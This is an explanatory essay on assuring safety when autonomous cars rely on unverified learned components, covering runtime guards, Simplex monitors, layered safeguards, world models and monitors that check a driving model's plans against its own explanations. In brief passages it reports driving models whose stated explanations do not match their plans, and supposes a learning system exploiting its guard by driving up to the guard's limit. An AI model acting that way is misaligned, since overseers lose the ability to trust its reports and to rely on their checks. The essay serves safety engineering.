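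The first stage of a rollout usually misses rare faults. The company would have to keep the update on 10% of its cars for 60 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault that occurs once in 10 million miles. Choosing the cars well can help more than waiting. A first stage that includes every city and many night trips past roadworks may expose a fault in reading cones much sooner than the table suggests.

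A small rollout stage is also a poor test for failures that occur only when many cars are involved. If only 1% of a fleet needs help at dark traffic signals, remote workers can respond immediately. Microsoft's outage may be an example. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) reports that the company blamed a "scalability defect" introduced in July, four months before the outage. Engineers can look for such faults by simulating a whole fleet under stress, such as when every traffic light in a district is off, but only if they think of the stress in advance.

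Releasing updates in stages also delays good ones. In a separate incident, an urgent Microsoft fix took five or six days to reach all its systems. The company now wants to deploy a safe worldwide fix within an hour of detecting its most urgent security problems, which leaves little time to check the fix for faults. Restricting where cars drive eases this conflict between speed and checking. Waymo's freeway restrictions gave it about four weeks in May and June to prepare its update.

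## Can simpler safeguards make an unverified AI component safe to use?

Waymo took its cars off the freeways, which removed the danger posed by closed lanes before the company had repaired the software. Engineers can build a similar safeguard into the machine itself by leaving the learned component as it is and adding a simpler part that stops it from causing harm.

### Two positions

In what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective, engineers assume that the learned component will sometimes fail, and rely on simpler parts around it that they can examine and verify in the usual way. In the trustworthiness perspective, they seek assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. SMIRK's safety case is close to the trustworthiness perspective, because much of its evidence concerns the pedestrian detector and its data.

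Many systems fall in between, depending on how much credit the safety case gives the learned component. Suppose a car may fail to brake in at most 1 in 100,000 emergencies. If the learned component gets no credit, the guard has to meet that target alone. If engineers can show that the learned component fails in at most 1 in 100 emergencies, and that the guard fails independently of it, the guard can fail in up to 1 in 1,000.

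Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end because testing can't establish very low failure rates and nobody understands large networks well enough to make up for that. They also think supporters of the trustworthiness position often underestimate how much confidence a dangerous system needs. But a simple guard can only make simple checks. It can stop a car from hitting a wall but can't determine whether a proposed cancer treatment suits the patient. Assurance of the component itself is more valuable for tasks like choosing a treatment.

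Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers can often document a system's safety without assuring the AI. Proving that an AI component is safe usually means constraining it, which sacrifices some of the ability it was chosen for. In their example, a car uses AI for adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings, while conventional software handles collision avoidance and lane keeping. For lane keeping, they suggest a cable buried in the road, which would work for a shuttle on a fixed route but be impractical for most cars. They acknowledge that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving.

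### How a guarded system works

A common design is the Simplex architecture, which *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes as a verified safety controller running alongside an unverified, high-performance one. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding the current speed for the next half second.
2. A runtime monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the system safe after that action. The states in which it could are called the safe envelope.
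3. If the action keeps the system inside the envelope, it goes ahead. Otherwise the verified backup takes control.

The monitor only has to check whether the backup could still prevent an accident after the proposed action, not whether the action is a good one.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the envelope depends on the stopping distance. If the car's speed is *v*, the brakes take *t* seconds to respond, and the car then decelerates at *a*, it needs:

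*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

With a half-second delay, this gives:

| Speed | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h (10 m/s) | 12 m | 18 m |
| 72 km/h (20 m/s) | 39 m | 60 m |
| 108 km/h (30 m/s) | 79 m | 128 m |

Suppose the car is travelling at 72 km/h on a dry road, 50 metres from the obstacle, and the monitor checks a new proposal every half second. If the learned controller proposes to hold its speed, the car will travel 10 metres before the next check and then need 39 metres to stop, for a total of 49 metres, so the monitor accepts. If the controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will travel slightly further before the next check and then need 42 metres to stop from its higher speed. The total is just over 52 metres, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the backup applies the brakes.

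Engineers can prove that this calculation is correct, but the proof depends on the assumed grip. If the monitor is set for a dry road and the road is wet, it may let the car get within 39 metres of an obstacle at 72 km/h before the backup takes over. Even with the backup braking as hard as it can, the car will then hit the obstacle at about 47 km/h. If the monitor is always set for a wet road, it will intervene 21 metres earlier than necessary on dry roads.

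*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) applies a similar idea to adaptive cruise control, assuming the main controller is faulty. The safety requirement is a curve relating speed to distance. The paper divides this curve into four segments and translates it into a formal model, which enters a violation state whenever the car breaks the requirement.

### Adding AI to an existing plant

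Winther and Fredriksen consider two ways to add AI to a system that already works. In the first, an industrial plant has a conventional controller and an independent safety system that shuts it down in an emergency. The operator adds an AI controller and a monitor that returns control to the conventional controller if the AI performs badly. The safety system is unchanged, so Winther and Fredriksen regard mistakes by the AI as mainly a reliability problem, because they cause shutdowns rather than accidents. The AI could keep learning during operation, since the safety argument does not depend on how the AI works.

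The safety system can fail too, so the accident rate still depends on how often it is needed. Suppose the safety system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the old controller needs it once every ten years, an accident will happen about once in 10,000 years. If the AI needs it once a month, an accident will happen about once in 83 years with the same safety system. The monitor therefore has to keep emergencies rare as well as avoid unnecessary shutdowns, and engineers should measure how often emergencies occur.

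The second case has no separate safety system, so the monitor and the old controller have to provide the safety. Engineers must then show three things:

- The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can keep the system safe from the state in which it receives it.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old controller to fail.

The time a monitor has to act depends on how quickly the system changes. If a tank warms by one degree a minute and becomes dangerous 20 degrees above its normal limit, the monitor has 20 minutes to act. If a car starts to skid, the monitor may have a few tenths of a second.

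### The guard has to see the road

Some guards don't need machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a defined block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

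A safeguard is much harder to build for a car on a city street, because it needs the locations of other people. If it uses the main system's list of detected objects, the car can still hit a pedestrian who isn't on the list, even if the safeguard correctly calculates the stopping distance for every object that is. If it builds its own list with a neural network, engineers have to assure that network, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

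Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight architectures, which combine a few basic options:

| Type of guard | How it perceives the road | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional backup | Simple sensing, such as radar, without machine learning | It recognises few hazards and brakes late and hard |
| Check on planned actions | The main system's learned perception | It misses whatever the main system misses |
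| Check with diverse perception | A second learned system, possibly with different sensors | Both systems may miss the same person |
| Several layers | Learned perception for the first guard, simple sensing for the last | The final layer still recognises few hazards |

They consider only designs with a conventional backup that can be assured to a high standard, and such a backup covers a limited range of accidents. A US study they cite sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, only some of which were forward collisions. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all in side-on collisions at intersections.

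In the last second of an emergency, the guard's choice of response is simple because the car can only brake or swerve. One argument is that the cause of the emergency therefore hardly matters, but the guard still has to detect a vehicle coming from the side.

### Diversity and defence in depth

A second perception system helps most when it fails on different people from the first. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can ever prove to a high standard that two systems fail differently, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. But the second system can have an easier task. The main system has to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists and predict where each will go, while the second could treat everything as an unidentified object and keep the car out of a large box around it. Such a system would have been less vulnerable to the changing labels at Tempe.

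Defence in depth layers safeguards so that each one deals with problems the previous one missed. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal operation and a highly assured system that shuts the plant down. Between these two layers, a limitation system brings the plant back within safe limits while it keeps running, which makes disruptive shutdowns rarer.

A car could have similar layers. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The conventional backup can't identify the object, so it would brake hard at the last moment. A learned safety layer between them could detect the unidentified object earlier and change lanes. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, also put the main responsibility for safety on a simple last layer, and want the outer layers to be good enough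 that the last one is ideally never needed. They add that checks based only on physics, such as time to collision, leave out how people interact. For example, when a ball rolls into the road, a driver slows down because a child may follow it, but a calculation based on the ball's path may show no danger.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a cross-check within perception, in which the system predicts what its sensors should detect next and investigates large errors. If a tracked vehicle suddenly disappears, a second process might infer that a white lorry is hiding it against a bright sky. The car could then slow down and look for the lorry. They think this design could justify modest confidence, enough to reduce how often the backup is needed but not enough to replace the backup.

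### Micro-ODDs

No single simple guard suits every road, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into much narrower sets of conditions, each with its own guard. Following Koopman, they call these sets micro-ODDs. In dense traffic, a guard could use forward-looking radar to trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, a guard could use cameras and conventional image processing to detect hazards further ahead and slow the car. Each guard should miss fewer hazards and raise fewer false alarms than one designed for both settings.

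The car also needs a detector to choose the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without AI. That is plausible for telling a motorway from a city street, which the detector could do with a map. It is less plausible when motorway traffic suddenly stops, because the map would not show that the car needs a different guard. Engineers would have to show that the car remains safe during such a transition, perhaps by running both guards until it is over.

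### False alarms

A safeguard that reacts to every faint sign of danger will often intervene unnecessarily. Suppose a car's safeguard checks the road ten times a second and is needed once in 10,000 hours of driving. Even if only one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car will brake for no reason about once every 28 hours, or 360 times for each real emergency.

Engineers can make the guard brake only after it detects an obstacle in three checks in a row. This removes false alarms that last for a single image, but not those caused by a metal sign that stays in view for several seconds. It also delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 72 km/h travels 4 metres. Uber's system at Tempe suppressed braking for one second, also to avoid reacting to false alarms.

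The guard also affects how the main system has to drive. The main system must avoid even safe manoeuvres if they come close enough to another car to trigger emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers have to design the layers together, while keeping them different enough not to fail for the same reasons. If the main system keeps learning with the guard switched on, it might learn to drive right up to the guard's limit, because the guard prevents the crashes that would have taught it to keep further away.

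### Systems that cannot simply stop

Guards work best when the system has a safe state that it can reach quickly. A train can usually stop, and railway signals turn red when they fail. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its backup must be able to fly and land it. A ventilator can't safely switch itself off while a patient depends on it either.

Stopping is only sometimes safe for a car. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a collision, and stopped robotaxis have blocked emergency vehicles. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her several yards as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is normally a cautious response to a collision, but the system needed to detect that someone was under the car to recognise that it was dangerous here.

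### Modelling the conditions for safe operation

A guard's assumptions about its surroundings can be wrong even if its calculations are right. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes stating those assumptions in a form that both people and machines can check. The proposed models combine fixed rules, probabilities and causal links to describe the conditions under which a system can operate safely. Engineers can use them to analyse hazards, derive requirements and monitor the system in operation.

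For example, suppose fog reduces the distance at which a car can detect a pedestrian to 40 metres. The earlier stopping formula gives a maximum speed of about 73 km/h on a dry road or 58 km/h on a wet one. A causal model would show how fog affects detection distance, and how detection distance and grip determine the permitted speed. The monitor could then lower the speed limit as the fog thickened, and an auditor could trace why the limit changed.

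*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) bases its case for this approach on the difference between predicting what usually happens and working out what would happen if conditions changed. Drivers tend to slow down in fog, so a model trained on their records might predict few serious crashes in fog. That would not mean a car could safely keep its normal speed.

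The approach still depends on engineers including the right causes in the model. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that better-calibrated probabilities can't account for a hazard that the model leaves out. If the model has no variable for ice, it won't lower the speed limit on an icy bridge. The paper also recommends keeping the model separate from the safety filter that accepts, changes or rejects each action.

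Large AI models could help build these descriptions from camera images, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that perception errors would carry over into the descriptions. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with hazard analysis and safety requirements for automated driving. The example shows how engineers could apply the method, but it doesn't measure how many collisions a monitor based on it would prevent.

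### Checking whether a car does what it says

Distance checks can't detect every error by a vision-language-action model. If the model misinterprets an instruction and turns the car right instead of left, the car may still keep a safe distance from everything around it. *Causal Scene Narration* therefore adds a monitor that checks whether the car is going in the intended direction and still making progress.

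Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) use a driving model's own explanation as the standard in *Drive the Thoughts*. They studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia that writes a short explanation, such as "change lane left", and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. They collected 150 explanations, each with its planned path, in a simulator built from real drives.

First, people judged whether each explanation was a sensible basis for driving. They rejected 50 of the 150, mostly for describing things that the camera images did not support. They accepted 40 of the 52 explanations for following another vehicle, but only 16 of the 42 for changing lanes. Of the 100 accepted explanations, 26 did not match the planned path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

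The researchers then tested automatic monitors on these 100 cases. Most used another AI model as a judge to score how well the path matched the explanation. The judges did much better when they also received the path's position relative to the lane. Without this information, a car that moved slightly left within a lane that curved right could appear to be moving right.

| Monitor | Mismatches found, of 26 | Matching paths wrongly flagged, of 74 | Typical time per check |
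|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path only | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane position | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with lane position | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Jev 1.14, with lane position | 23 | 22 | 0.1 s |

Alpamayo plans a new path every tenth of a second. Of the judges timed, only Jev could nearly keep up, and it wrongly flagged almost a third of the matching paths as mismatches. Waiting for two mismatches in a row reduced false alarms for another judge, but also cut the share of mismatches it found from 88% to 60%.

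The best monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, it flagged only seven. It cannot catch an unsafe path that matches its explanation. In the full set of 150, people had already rejected the explanations for eight of the 17 unsafe paths, so those paths were excluded from the test. A car would first need an automatic way to reject bad explanations. The monitors were tested only on recorded plans, so the experiment can't show whether acting on their alarms would make driving safer.

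*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct check. One AI model lists facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. A separate driving model proposes paths, and fixed rules remove any path that contradicts those facts. The check raised the score on a difficult driving test by 2.4 points. A control that made changes at the same moments without using the facts scored 2.0 points lower than the check, but the margin of error for that difference included zero.

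When the rules used exact facts from maps and human labels, their advantage over the corresponding control rose to 3.6 points and was statistically clear, so the rules seem useful when the facts are right. But the AI model missed about a third of the red lights in real images, so perception was again the weak point. The main benefit so far is that an investigator can trace each intervention to the fact behind it and check whether that fact was true.

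### Assurance cases that answer objections

The safety case for a guard should include the strongest objections to it. This is part of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing assurance cases. They want people to challenge the argument deliberately and the argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. An objection that could defeat a claim is called a defeater.

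A team might claim that its braking guard prevents collisions with stationary obstacles. Some of the defeaters would be:

| Objection | Possible answer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The road may be more slippery than the guard assumes | Assume a wet road unless sensors show good grip | Ice that begins just ahead of the car |
| Radar may not separate a stopped vehicle from the background | Add a different type of sensor | Conditions that affect both sensors |
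| The main system may prevent the guard from braking | Give the guard its own connection to the brakes | Faults in the brakes themselves |

If the team writes down its remaining doubts, an auditor can investigate each one, and the team can monitor some of them in service. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which check the smaller claims that support the main claim. If a safety case assumes that a car stays at least a metre from pedestrians, the manufacturer can count how often its cars come closer. A car that often does so may have a dirty sensor, but frequent violations across the fleet suggest that the design or the safety case is wrong, and the manufacturer can find this out before anyone is hurt.

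Waymo's 2023 description of its safety case similarly includes an assessment of how credible the argument and evidence are. A reviewer looking for defeaters in the case for the school-bus fix would have asked what else could make a car pass a stopped school bus, and one answer was a mistake by a remote assistant.
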